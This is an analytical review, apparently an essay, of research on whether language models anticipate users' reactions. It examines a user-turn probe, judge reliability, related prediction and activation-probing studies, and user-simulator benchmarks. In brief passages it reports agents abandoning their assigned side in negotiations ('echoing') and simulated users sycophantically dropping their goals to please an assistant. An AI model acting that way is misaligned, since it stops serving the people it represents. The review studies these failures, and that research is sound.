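Shekkizhar and colleagues also further trained Qwen3.5-2B in the style of CollabLLM. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 multi-turn examples and another with reinforcement learning. Both methods targeted only the quality of the assistant's answers, and the training data did not overlap with the test datasets. All columns except the first show follow-up rates.

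| Version of Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K accuracy (%) | IFBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | HealthBench (%) | Coval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 36.7 | 19.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.3 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 46.5 | 29.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning increased the number of follow-ups on IFBench from 3 to 144, but the model lost more than a third of its accuracy on GSM8K. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the model forgot earlier training or overfitted to the small set of examples. Reinforcement learning increased follow-ups less, without a similar loss of accuracy. Its gain on Coval, from 18 to 27 of 93 conversations, could be due to chance, but its gains on IFBench and GPQA Diamond are too large for that.

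The paper concludes that collaborative training produces interaction awareness as a side effect. But the supervised result could also be explained by the model partly losing its tendency to repeat the prompt. Before this training, it already wrote follow-ups to 21.7 percent of IFBench prompts at temperature 1, but to almost none with greedy decoding. Weakening the tendency to repeat would make these follow-ups more common, and the forgetting that hurt the model's maths could have weakened it. This explanation fits the reinforcement learning result less well, since the model's maths improved slightly.

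Training also changed the answers the model was reacting to. A collaborative assistant tends to ask more questions, which give the next message something to respond to. But the follow-up rates also rose on HealthBench and Coval, where the answers came from existing conversations and stayed the same, so the new answers can't be the whole explanation. These two datasets are therefore the best evidence that training changed how the model writes user turns. Having the trained model react to the original model's answers could show how much the new answers contributed on the benchmarks.

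The experiment didn't compare the trained models with one trained on the same number of ordinary multi-turn conversations, so it can't show that collaboration was what mattered. Shekkizhar and colleagues also didn't test whether people found the trained models more helpful. They suggest using the follow-up rate as an indicator of collaboration quality, but the version with the highest rate is also the one that became much worse at maths. They call this part of the study preliminary, and it involved only one small model.

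### Training data and chat templates

A model may fail to react because of how its developers prepared the training data. Shekkizhar and colleagues discuss several such explanations. They generally reply that the probe is meant to reveal the effects of training, so an artefact of training is a finding rather than a flaw in the test.

Most of a model's post-training examples may have contained a single question and a single answer, which would teach the model that a user header introduces a new question. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept this and respond that such training never taught the model to react, which is the gap they want to detect. That reply is fair if interaction awareness means only a tendency to write reactions after a user header. But a model could have learned from forums and interviews how people react to answers, and learned from chat data that reactions don't usually follow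 a user header. It would then score close to zero even though it knows how people react.

The marker that closes the assistant's message might also signal that the conversation is over. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that if this alone explained the follow-up rates, models with the same template should have similar rates, yet rates within the Qwen3.5 family range from 0.0 to 13.1 percent across models and datasets. The template therefore can't be the sole explanation, but it could still contribute, because models in one family can receive different post-training, and the same marker may be a stronger signal in some than in others.

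Developers may also follow different conventions about what comes after a user header, such as an independent request or a continuation of the conversation. Shekkizhar and colleagues can't rule this out without access to the post-training data. They take the higher follow-up rates in the held-out conversations as a sign that the ability is present but depends on context. However, the higher rates also fit the explanation based on conventions, because a longer conversation may include earlier user messages that respond to earlier answers, and these would show the model which convention applies.

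Loss masking raises a related doubt, because the text a model generates after a user header may be little more than a by-product of training. Naous and colleagues point out that post-training optimises models to give exhaustive, well-structured answers, while real users put as little effort as possible into each turn. The training experiment partly answers this doubt. The follow-up rate rose even though the model was not trained to write user turns, so masking does not make a low rate inevitable.

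### What a bare user header elicits

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method for producing training data, provides independent evidence. The researchers gave two Llama 3 assistant models an open user header and nothing else, and the models wrote 4 million user requests and then answered them. The requests were good enough to train on. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 of these pairs, scored 25.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 22.9 percent for Meta's own assistant version. It scored slightly lower than Meta's version on another test, Arena-Hard (18.9 against 20.6).

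Xu and colleagues report that the method works even for models whose developers masked the user's tokens. They suggest that such models keep an implicit memory of the requests they processed in training, but leave the idea for future research. If their finding is right, models trained with masking still have expectations about what a user will write.

In an empty conversation, at least, the models follow the user header with a complete, self-contained request. This doesn't show that they were unable to react to an answer, since there was none to react to. It does make the explanation based on header conventions more plausible, because a model that strongly associates the header with a fresh request would have to depart from that association to write a reaction.

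Qwen models usually restated the existing request, although we would expect them to invent unrelated tasks if the header simply prompted a new request. Perhaps the request already in the conversation is the easiest one to produce, but neither paper tests this.

Xu and colleagues also extended their method to longer conversations. After the model had answered its own request, they opened another user header and let it continue, which is almost the same procedure as the user-turn probe. The models, especially the smaller one, occasionally stopped writing as the user, so the researchers added a system prompt to keep them in that role. Two research groups have therefore found that assistant models can lose the user's role after an answer.

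Xu and colleagues' word "occasionally" suggests a much lower failure rate than Shekkizhar and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and conversations. Xu and colleagues also had to sample, because greedy decoding from the same bare header would have given the same request every time. Sampling produced far more follow-ups in most of the models Shekkizhar and colleagues tested.

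### What should count as a reaction?

Even if training explains a low follow-up rate, the rate may still be a poor measure of awareness. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures the property it is supposed to.

Real users often change the subject or leave once they have an answer, yet the probe counts an unrelated new task or an empty turn as a failure. Counting new tasks as acceptable would raise the share of acceptable turns only slightly in the combined results for the five benchmarks, from 2.1 to 3.5 percent for Qwen, from 4.2 to 5.0 for gpt-oss and from 1.9 to 2.8 for GLM-4.7. Empty and very short turns matter more for Qwen, but the text alone can't show whether they represent a satisfied user or a model that failed to produce anything sensible.

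Verbatim copying is harder to defend, since real users would rarely retype a whole maths problem after receiving the correct solution. The frequent copying by Qwen models therefore differs from how people converse, whatever its cause.

It is less clear how high the follow-up rate should be. Shekkizhar and colleagues report no rate for messages written by people, although the same judge could label the original user messages from the held-out conversations. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B's rate of 54.4 percent on HealthBench would be close to the human rate if people wrote genuine follow-ups 60 percent of the time, but far below it if they did so 95 percent of the time.

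The benchmark problems have no human reactions to compare with. Someone who asks how many arm-wrestling matches John lost may read the answer and leave. Even a perfect model of users might therefore have a low follow-up rate on GSM8K, so the difference between a model's rate and 100 percent doesn't measure its shortcomings.

A turn can also react to the answer and still be wrong about the user. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study that collected users' own accounts of their thoughts, includes a person who asked only for a three-day workout split and was annoyed to also get tips and nutrition advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview predicted that the user was satisfied and would send a natural follow-up. The probe could count such a follow-up as genuine, so a high rate of genuine turns isn't evidence that a model anticipates users accurately.

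The reasoning traces from gpt-oss raise the opposite problem, because the judge can accept text that no user would write. Excluding every turn that opens with the private-analysis marker would show how much of the gpt-oss models' follow-up rate depends on these traces.

### How far can we trust the judge?

To check the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, Shekkizhar and colleagues had AI researchers label sets of 100 conversations with generated user turns. The annotators did not know which model had written a turn or how any judge had labelled it. One set reflected the natural mix of turns, while another included many that two judges had labelled differently. GPT-5.4-mini's labels matched the annotators' on 94.0 percent of the first set and 87.0 percent of the second. Across both sets, its kappa was 0.726, compared with 0.311 for GPT-5.4-nano, the earlier judge.

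This is good support for the basic decision about whether a turn is a follow-up. The figure may be slightly inflated, because Shekkizhar and colleagues chose GPT-5.4-mini partly for its results on these same sets. They also did not measure how often annotators agreed, so we don't know how 0.726 compares with the agreement between two people. On the eight labels, the judge agreed with people only 58.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.481. The breakdown of how each model family fails is therefore less reliable than the follow-up rates, except for the exact copies, which software identifies before the judge is used.

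Changing the judge cut gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate on HealthBench from 21.2 to 4.8 percent but left the rates for Qwen models about the same or slightly higher, so no single correction could convert one judge's results into the other's. The full GPT-5.4 was a little stricter still, accepting 18.1 percent of 965 turns that included many difficult cases, compared with 22.4 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 37.9 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. However, it agreed less well with people than GPT-5.4-mini did on the difficult set (77.0 percent), so a stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

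These problems have little effect on the near-zero rates on GSM8K. If the judge had wrongly accepted 2 percent of user turns there, the rates would have been about 2 percent, but most models' rates were below 1 percent. Intermediate rates and comparisons between model families depend much more on the judge.

With the current judge, gpt-oss-120b is far ahead of the original Qwen3.5-2B on GPQA Diamond but far behind it on HealthBench. If the probe measured one general ability, we would expect the same model to lead on both. Shekkizhar and colleagues themselves conclude that interaction awareness is a family of behaviours shaped by training rather than a single capability. "Awareness" is a misleading name for these behaviours because it suggests something a model either has or lacks.

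### Behaviour and internal representations

Shekkizhar and colleagues limit their claims to what a model writes under the user header. They acknowledge that a model could represent the conversation in detail internally and still restate the question, if nothing in its training encouraged it to express that detail in a user turn. They accept this limitation because they think awareness that matters in deployment must eventually appear in generated text.

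A deployed assistant doesn't normally write user turns. If it anticipates a user's reaction, the anticipation will appear in its own answer. An airline assistant that expects the customer to ask about the price can state the fare difference when it offers to rebook. A model might do this reliably and still repeat the customer's request when it generates the next user turn.

Shekkizhar and colleagues write that a model that fails the probe lacks the interaction awareness needed for richer tests such as τ²-Bench. Their results don't support this, because a model can fail the probe under greedy decoding and still write many follow-ups when sampled. They also did not compare follow-up rates with success on τ²-Bench.

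The behavioural claim is enough for a developer to compare a model before and after a stage of training, provided the conversations, template, temperature and judge stay the same. A change in the rate would show that training had altered what the model writes after a user header. The developer would still have to read the turns to find out whether the model had started writing as a user, stopped copying the prompt or started continuing its own answers. A claim about what the model represents would need a different experiment. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal activations for information about the next user message, which could be present even when the model only copies the question.

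## What do other tests show about whether models anticipate their users?

The user-turn probe has a model write the user's turn, which models rarely do, so a low follow-up rate may partly reflect the unfamiliar role. Other researchers have asked models directly what a user will say, trained them to predict replies, or looked inside them for information about the user.

### Asking for the next message

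The conversations in *ThoughtTrace* come from 1,058 people who signed up through Prolific and chatted with one of 20 language models about tasks of their own choosing. As they chatted, they wrote notes, which the assistants never saw, about why they had sent a message or what they thought of an answer. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then predicted the user's next message, once from the conversation alone and once with the notes added. One of the other two models scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for how closely its meaning matched the real message. The average was 21.6 without the notes and 30.6 with them. The judge's instructions define 25 as minimal overlap and 50 as a partial match, so even the predictions made with the notes usually missed the main point. The notes helped Claude Opus 4.6 most (from 21.3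 to 35.5) and GPT-5.4 least (from 21.4 to 27.4).

In one conversation, a user asked what to do in Paris and received an itinerary of about 1,500 words, which ended by asking for travel dates, budget and interests. Without the notes, Gemini predicted that the user would call the plan amazing and supply the details. But the user had noted that the answer was "almost overwhelming", and next asked for just the top three activities. With the notes, all three models predicted a request for a shorter list. The user-turn probe would probably count Gemini's first prediction, too, as a genuine reaction, although it misjudges the user.

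No person tried to predict the same messages, so the scores don't show that models are worse at this than people. Several replies are often plausible, so even a good predictor would frequently choose the wrong one. The test also included only examples whose notes an LLM judge had rated as informative beyond the conversation, which favours the notes and probably makes prediction from the conversation alone look harder than it usually is. Users also don't always say what they think. One person learning the piano noted that an answer had too many bullet points but never said so in the conversation, and Gemini wrongly predicted a complaint about formatting.

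### Forecasting a reply before sending the answer

An assistant could use even an imperfect forecast of the user's reply to improve its answer. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do this. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and intend.) At each turn, the assistant asks a question, writes a draft, or submits the last draft the user saw. After each draft, the software opens a user message labelled as anticipated, and the assistant writes the reply it expects. A fixed set of rules checks this reply for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a question mark or the word "wrong". If the rules find any, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before the user sees it.

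The forecast appears under a user header, as in the probe, but here the model has instructions to write it and training to make it accurate. During training, Qwen3-32B plays the user and replies to every draft, including the discarded ones. The loss is

L = L_RL + η · λ · L_pred.

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, where the reward is the task score minus a small penalty for the user's effort. L_pred is the average negative log-probability that the assistant assigns to the tokens of the simulated user's replies. The constant λ sets the weight of L_pred, and η reduces that weight whenever L_pred would dominate the update. The assistant therefore trains directly on the user's words, which a standard loss mask would exclude.

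The table shows the percentage of maths problems solved, the percentage of coding tests passed, and the word overlap between the finished document and a reference text (0 to 100). The last column gives an LLM judge's score, also from 0 to 100, for how well the forecasts matched the simulated user's replies.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Maths | Coding | Writing | Forecast match (maths / coding / writing) |
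|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, simple prompt | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 | – |
| Forecast and revise, no prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 29.9 / 30.4 / 33.0 |
| Forecast and revise, with prediction training | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 | 46.6 / 47.1 / 41.7 |

Prediction training clearly improved the forecasts. Reinforcement learning alone helped much less, even though the model wrote forecasts throughout training. On a separate word-overlap measure, the forecasts of the model trained only with reinforcement learning rose from 10.4 to 15.8 in writing but fell from 13.8 to 12.8 in coding. These results qualify the probe's finding that collaborative training increases follow-ups as a side effect. Rewarding good collaboration may somewhat improve a model's expectations of users, but training on users' replies improves them far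 more.

The forecasts' effect on task performance is less certain. In maths, the full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.5 points, and the method without prediction training beat it by 3.7. Prediction training therefore added 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 on each score. It also added 4.1 points in coding and 1.1 in writing. When Zeng and colleagues removed the effort penalty, prediction training added 5.0 points in maths, 6.3 in coding and 1.1 in writing. All six differences favour prediction training, so a real benefit is likely, but each is small relative to its uncertainty. Users also sent 17 percent fewer replies in writing tasks and 8 percent fewer in coding.

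Better anticipation may not explain the whole benefit. The simulated user knows requirements that the assistant doesn't, so training on its replies also teaches the assistant what such tasks tend to require. No people took part, so the assistant may have learned the habits of Qwen3-32B rather than those of users in general. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

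### Knowing what someone knows and predicting what they will do

A model can understand a person's situation and still fail to use that understanding. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after learning that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

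| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o did much worse than guessing on the judgment question, so it must have made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. It tended to judge people like Mary as if they knew what the reader knows. When the prompt included GPT-4o's own answer about awareness, its accuracy rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent on behaviour and from 15.3 to 42.2 percent on judgment. The model had the relevant knowledge but often didn't apply it without this reminder.

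Later models did not steadily close this gap. GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on awareness but well below the older o1-preview on behaviour. It is the newest of the 21 models Gu and colleagues tested, and it predates the GPT-5.4 used in ThoughtTrace, so these scores may not describe current models.

The stories are about fictional characters, not the model's own users, but they are still a reason not to rely on direct questions about a user's state of mind. An airline agent might correctly say that a customer hasn't read the fare rules, yet be surprised when the customer asks for a change the rules forbid.

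### Reading the user from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for information about users inside a model. They often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. This technique is different from the user-turn probe. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1.

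*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares those results with classifiers that use only the wording of the conversations and no language model. These scored nearly the same, at 0.92 to 0.98, because role-played users had written the messages and their word choices revealed the attributes. The original results therefore show that the activations preserve information already in the text, but they are weak evidence that the model had formed a picture of its user. Probing seems to be harder on real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), linear probes on Gemma and Llama models beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers.

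A model's answers may also fail to reflect information in its activations. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small exploratory study that also used synthetic conversations, linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations identified the user's age group with up to 95 percent accuracy. When asked directly, the model mostly answered "child", whatever the user's age. Pushing the activations towards the correct age group made its answers more accurate, but this doesn't show that the model could have found the correct answer itself, because the intervention supplied it.

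Even if a model inferred a user's age or education perfectly, that wouldn't show that it expects a particular reply. An airline agent might know that a customer is 70 and have no idea whether the customer will accept a cancellation. The agent might also expect a question about the price without knowing anything about the customer, because most people would ask.

Knowing a person's habits is more useful for prediction. *Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues, 2026) used smartwatches to record the everyday conversations of 14 people for 7 to 10 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro then predicted the intention behind a person's next utterance, such as deflecting a question, and another model scored the predictions from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.463 without any history, 0.597 with rules about how that person behaves in particular situations, and 0.460 with another participant's rules.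 The benefit therefore came from knowing how that particular person tends to respond, though the study covered few people and didn't test whether demographic details would have helped.

### Agents that lose their roles

Three of the researchers who developed the user-turn probe had previously studied conversations between two language models. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one model play a customer and another play a seller in car sales, hotel bookings or supply contracts. Each agent had private goals and tools. An agent echoes if it abandons its role and starts to speak or act like its partner. In one conversation, the customer's agent began proposing a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted.

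Across more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates ranged from about 5 to 70 percent depending on the model. GPT-4o's rate was 58 percent in car sales but 17 percent in supply contracts, while Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed between 64 and 73 percent in every setting. Reasoning models averaged 32.8 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for models without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. On average, echoing began at turn 7.6. Explicitly instructing the model to represent only the customer didn't eliminate echoing.

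Shekkizhar and colleagues found echoing in conversations that ended in a completed transaction, as 93 percent of all conversations did, so the problem was easy to overlook. An LLM judge identified the echoing, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91.1 percent of a sample of 150 conversations. When each agent had to state its role in every message, the rate of echoing fell to about 9 percent. Part of the difference from the overall averages comes from the choice of models, because this test left out the Gemini models, including the one that echoed most.

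Models playing customers echoed more often than models playing sellers, which fits the suspicion that assistant models drift towards the side that provides a service. But 22 model configurations played customers and only three played sellers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role. Echoing is also poor evidence about anticipation, because an agent that is supposed to represent a customer but starts talking like a hotel may still predict a hotel's words very well.

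### What a convergent test would need

These studies used different models, conversations and scores, so their results can't show whether the user-turn probe measures the same thing as an explicit prediction or a linear probe. A direct comparison would apply all three methods to the same open-weight models and the same conversations. ThoughtTrace would be a good starting point because it records what real users wrote next and often what they thought. It includes 70 conversations with gpt-oss-120b, which was also tested with the user-turn probe. Those conversations contain a little over 100 user messages that follow an answer, enough for a pilot study.

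For each of these answers, researchers could sample several continuations under an open user header, then separately instruct the model to predict the next message. The same judge would check whether the messages in both sets react to the answer and how closely they match the real message. People should attempt the predictions too, to show how predictable the users were. For the internal measure, a linear probe could use the activations at the end of the answer to predict a feature of the next message, such as whether the user complains or changes the subject. The probe would have to beat a classifier given only the conversation's text, and training it would require many more conversations.

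If a model predicted users well when asked but repeated their requests under an open header, the header would probably be the problem. If the linear probe succeeded and both kinds of written message failed, the model would contain information that didn't appear in its messages. Agreement among all three measures across several models would be the best evidence that the measures reflect a common ability to anticipate users.

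## Why is probing a model through the user's turn different from simulating a user?

A developer simulates an airline customer to learn about the agent that serves the customer. A researcher probing a model opens a user header after the agent's offer, has the model that made the offer write the customer's reply, and uses that reply as evidence about the model.

| | User simulator | User-turn probe |
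|---|---|---|
| Under study | The assistant or agent that talks to the simulated user | The model that writes the user turn |
| Instructions | A goal, often with a persona and rules | None, only the conversation and an open user header |
| Weights | The developer may fine-tune or replace the model | The researcher must keep the weights of the model under study |
| Standard of comparison | What real users write and do, or the assigned task | The content of the conversation so far |
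| Failure | Differing from people, or departing from the task | Not reacting to anything specific in the conversation |
| Conclusion permitted | How an agent copes with such users, and with people if the simulator matches them | What the model tends to write under a user header in such conversations |

### An instrument and an object of study

A developer uses a simulator to test another agent. If the simulated customers are too polite, the developer can rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the simulator's model or switch to a different model without changing that agent. Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. With only a prompt, the Llama model produced valid conversations 0.4 percent of the time, at an estimated cost of $11.98 per 100 valid conversations. Training raised the rate to 46.2 percent and cut the cost to $0.11. The same number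 of valid conversations from prompted GPT-5.6-Sol would cost $205.20. These results support using UserLM-2.0 as a simulator, but they aren't evidence of what the original Llama model predicts its users will say.

The probe tests the model that writes the user turn, so improving its turns changes what the researcher measures. Suppose a model offers to cancel and rebook, then copies the customer's request when it writes the next user turn. An instruction to respond to the offer would probably stop the copying, but the higher follow-up rate would show only that the model can follow the instruction. Giving the model a goal would have a similar effect. The airline customer's instructions already include accepting a cancellation as a fallback, so a model that accepts one may only be following them.

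Fine-tuning also produces a different model to study, so Shekkizhar and colleagues were right to report a separate follow-up rate for each version of Qwen3.5-2B they trained. If they had trained the model on users' replies as well as the assistant's answers, a higher rate would have shown mainly that it had learned to write such replies.

The standards of comparison also differ, for example on repetition. In the real conversations that Gul and colleagues used as a reference, 33.3 percent of user messages only returned to sub-goals the user had already mentioned. About 12 percent of these conversations failed the quality check, which rejects users who repeat an earlier message word for word. A simulator that never repeated itself would be unrealistic, but the probe counts a restated request as a failure however often people restate theirs. Most of this human repetition probably isn't copying,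 since a user can ask for the same thing again while objecting to the answer.

### One answer, two replies

In the probe's astrophysics example, the assistant calculates the length of a journey from another galaxy. The two standards can conflict if the user replies, "ok thanks, next question".

The probe's judge would probably not accept this reply as a genuine follow-up, because it refers to nothing specific in the answer. But Zhou and colleagues found that people often write this tersely. The reply has four words, so it would narrowly miss their count of very short messages, but "thanks" would add to their count of polite ones. The User-Sim Index compares averages, so a single reply can't pass or fail it. A simulator could match people well if it wrote this line occasionally, but not if it wrote it after every answer.

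In its actual user turn, which the judge accepted, Qwen3.5-9B objected in 31 words that the problem had never stated the distance. A physics student might raise the same objection, but probably more briefly, since people's messages in SimulatorArena's maths tutoring averaged 15.5 words. If every simulated student wrote like Qwen3.5-9B, their messages would probably be too long and too formal compared with people's. Nobody has scored these two replies for realism, so these are predictions.

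Some user turns would do well by both standards. After writing a short and a long cover letter, GLM-4.7 continued as the user with "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further." The judge accepted this, and a real applicant could easily have written it. A verbatim copy of the astrophysics problem would do badly by both standards.

A reaction can also be grounded in the conversation and still be unrealistic in tone. In one retail task, GPT-4o played a customer who wanted to exchange a luggage set. When the agent apparently couldn't find the account, GPT-4o wrote, "Oh no, maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today!" and offered an email address. Under the probe's definition, this would probably count as a reaction to the failed search. Zhou and colleagues present it as an example of simulators exaggerating hesitation. The human participant with the same task simply apologised for not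 having the order number and asked whether that was okay.

### Does a good simulator show interaction awareness?

If the simulator is a trained user model, we can't use its quality to judge whether an assistant has interaction awareness, because the two models have different weights. Shekkizhar and colleagues make this point.

A prompted simulator is a harder case because it has the weights of an ordinary assistant. If a model can play a customer who responds sensibly to each offer when prompted, that is good evidence that a near-zero follow-up rate on the probe doesn't reflect inability. But it wouldn't show that the model produces such responses without instructions, which is what the probe measures.

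However, a high simulator score doesn't always mean that the simulated user responded to the assistant. Gul and colleagues had their judges and detectors read the user's messages but not the assistant's, because the assistants in real and simulated conversations wrote differently, and including their messages made the simulated conversations trivial to recognise. A simulated user could ignore every answer, raise the right sub-goals in natural language, end the conversation and still count as valid. This may rarely happen, but the scoring behind UserLM-2.0's 46.2 percent doesn't check for it directly.

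τ-bench demands more responsiveness, since the customer has to answer the agent's questions. Often a name, an order number or "yes" is enough. An agent might succeed about as often with such a customer as with people, even if the customer never comments on anything the agent has said.

### Does a low follow-up rate predict a poor simulator?

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that language models struggle to simulate users because they lack interaction awareness, not because they are bad at the task. They also conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily a better partner for self-play, in which one model takes both sides of a conversation. They didn't test any models as user simulators, so their argument depends on how closely the failures in the probe resemble those in simulation.

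They greatly overstate how much their findings overlap with those of Zhou and colleagues. They say that the failures they found (restating the prompt, planning an answer and slipping out of the user's role) are the same ones that Zhou and colleagues observed in prompted assistants. Zhou and colleagues mainly report too much politeness, early disclosure, poorly judged expressions of certainty, and a readiness to change plans after a problem. They don't report simulators that copied the whole prompt or planned an answer. They do measure identity confusion, by looking for service phrases such as "how may I help" in the user's messages. But the one model they name as an example is UserLM-8B, a trained user model, so this isn't an assistant that never learned to write as a user.

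Many simulation failures also involve reacting too readily to the assistant. When Naous and colleagues had the assistant ask the user for the answer, the four prompted models tried to answer their own question in 20 to 61 percent of cases. This breaks the user's role, but it also responds directly to the assistant's message, so the probe could count it as a genuine follow-up. When the assistant suggested a different topic, the same models abandoned their original question in 11 to 45 percent of cases. Naous and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a tendency to please the assistant. A lack of interaction awareness would not easily explain these failures, because the simulated user was too responsive to the assistant's suggestions.

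Results for stronger models suggest that style is often a larger problem than failures such as copying the intent, repeating a message or switching roles. Prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely made these mistakes, passing the quality check of Gul and colleagues in 98.9 percent of conversations. Only 2.1 percent of its conversations passed as natural, and 0.3 percent were valid. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the quality check 99.3 percent of the time and the naturalness test 10.2 percent. The quality judge may have missed some failures. In a small check, it was right about only 85 percent of the examples, and all of its errors were missed failures. But such failures can't explain most of the low naturalness scores.

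Smaller models fit the argument better. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B failed the quality check in about 41 percent of conversations and Qwen3.5-9B in about 20 percent. ToolSandbox's simulator also took on the assistant's role, and the earlier study of echoing found agents that began to speak for the other side. These cases resemble GLM-4.7 planning a résumé under the user header.

Assistant training could cause both kinds of failure without either causing the other. It teaches a model to solve problems in polished prose, which might lead it to start solving the problem again under a user header and to write overly tidy messages when prompted to play a customer. Naous and colleagues found some evidence that assistant training makes it harder for a model to learn to write user turns. When they fine-tuned assistant models on user turns, the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher, and therefore worse,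 perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter one (27.25 against 18.45). Among models without assistant training, the larger one did better. This difficulty can be overcome, though, since Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 from an assistant model.

Simulating a user also takes ordinary competence. If a simulated customer forgets the fallback flight, the simulation is poor even if the model predicts the agent's next offer.

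### Two models measured both ways

Two models from the probe study also have published results as simulators. One is gpt-oss-120b, which Zhou and colleagues give a User-Sim Index of 67.8, compared with 92.7 for people. It ranks 13th of 31 models, well ahead of Claude-Opus-4 (59.2). Its score for error reaction (77.0) is the fourth highest, but its score for information pattern (63.9) is among the five lowest. In the probe, it almost never reacted to maths answers, but its greedy follow-up rate on the science questions of GPQA Diamond was 16.7 or 20.7 percent, depending on the run.

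The maths result didn't predict an especially poor simulator, but the science result makes it unclear whether the model's follow-up rate is low at all. The error-reaction score also doesn't confirm that gpt-oss-120b responds well to an agent's mistakes, because it includes messages that don't follow a mistake.

Qwen3.5-9B had one of the higher follow-up rates in its family, with 13.1 percent on GPQA Diamond under greedy decoding and 36.0 percent on IFBench at temperature 1. As a prompted simulator, it covered 79.2 percent of the sub-goals, but only 2.8 percent of its conversations passed as natural and 1.6 percent were valid. Even on tasks with a single sub-goal, only 9 percent were valid. Its follow-up rate evidently didn't make it a realistic user. But all six prompted assistants did badly on this test, with valid rates between 0.3 and 6.7 percent, so its result is weak evidence about the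 effect of interaction awareness.

Qwen3.5-9B's two tests were unusually similar in one respect, because Gul and colleagues also used it as the assistant. When it played the user, it replied to answers from the same model, as in the probe's self-generated setting. But while the probe opens a user header, the software put the intent, the instructions and the conversation into one user message and used the model's reply, written as an assistant, as the next user turn.

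The conversations also differed. Gul and colleagues simulated chats of up to six user messages, and Zhou and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b pursue a customer's goal with GPT-5.2 as the agent, while the probe's benchmark queries were mostly self-contained problems with a single answer. The simulated Qwen3.5-9B user wrote at temperature 1, so the probe's main results, which use greedy decoding, aren't the right ones to compare. The probe's scores are for single turns, whereas the simulator scores are for whole conversations with Qwen3.5-9B and averages across many conversations with gpt-oss-120b. The two simulator studies also used different tests, so we can't check whether the model with the higher follow-up rate is the better simulator.

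### A crossed experiment

To test the link, researchers would have the same models write user turns both ways and score every turn by both standards. They could start with the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, since these have known goals, and add some ordinary chats. At chosen points, each open-weight model would write the user's next message under four conditions.

| | No instructions | Instructions to play the user |
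|---|---|---|
| User header | The user-turn probe | A simulator in the user's position |
| Assistant header | A control, in which the assistant continues | An ordinary prompted simulator |

The control would show how often the judge accepts text that merely continues the assistant's work. The instructions should come in two versions, with and without the user's goal, to separate the effect of the assigned role from the effect of the extra information. Each model should write several samples at temperature 1 and one with greedy decoding.

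A judge would then label each message as a genuine follow-up or not, and the researchers would separately compare the messages with real users' messages on length, politeness, disclosure and naturalness. They would score the real users' messages the same way, which would give the human follow-up rate that the probe study lacks and show how many realistic messages the probe rejects.

In a second stage, each model would play the customer for whole conversations under the usual prompt, with the same agent throughout. This would test whether models with higher follow-up rates in the probe lead to agent success rates closer to those with people. With the eleven models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested, a rank correlation would need to be about 0.62 to be statistically significant. With 30 models, about 0.36 would be enough. The analysis should also account for how well each model follows instructions,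 since that affects how well it simulates customers.

A correlation still wouldn't show that interaction awareness makes models better simulators, so the experiment also needs an intervention. The three versions of Qwen3.5-2B would be a convenient start, since both trained versions have higher follow-up rates than the original. If a lack of interaction awareness makes models poor simulators, the trained versions should play customers better under the same prompt. The version trained by reinforcement learning would give the cleaner test, because supervised fine-tuning also damaged the model's maths. A fourth version, trained on ordinary multi-turn conversations, would show whether any improvement depends on training for collaboration.

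If instructions alone turned a model that copies requests into a believable customer, its low follow-up rate would reflect the bare header more than its value as a simulator. Shekkizhar and colleagues' explanation would be stronger if models with low rates kept ignoring the agent's answers even with instructions, and if training that raised the rate also made them better at playing customers.

### Which method for which question?

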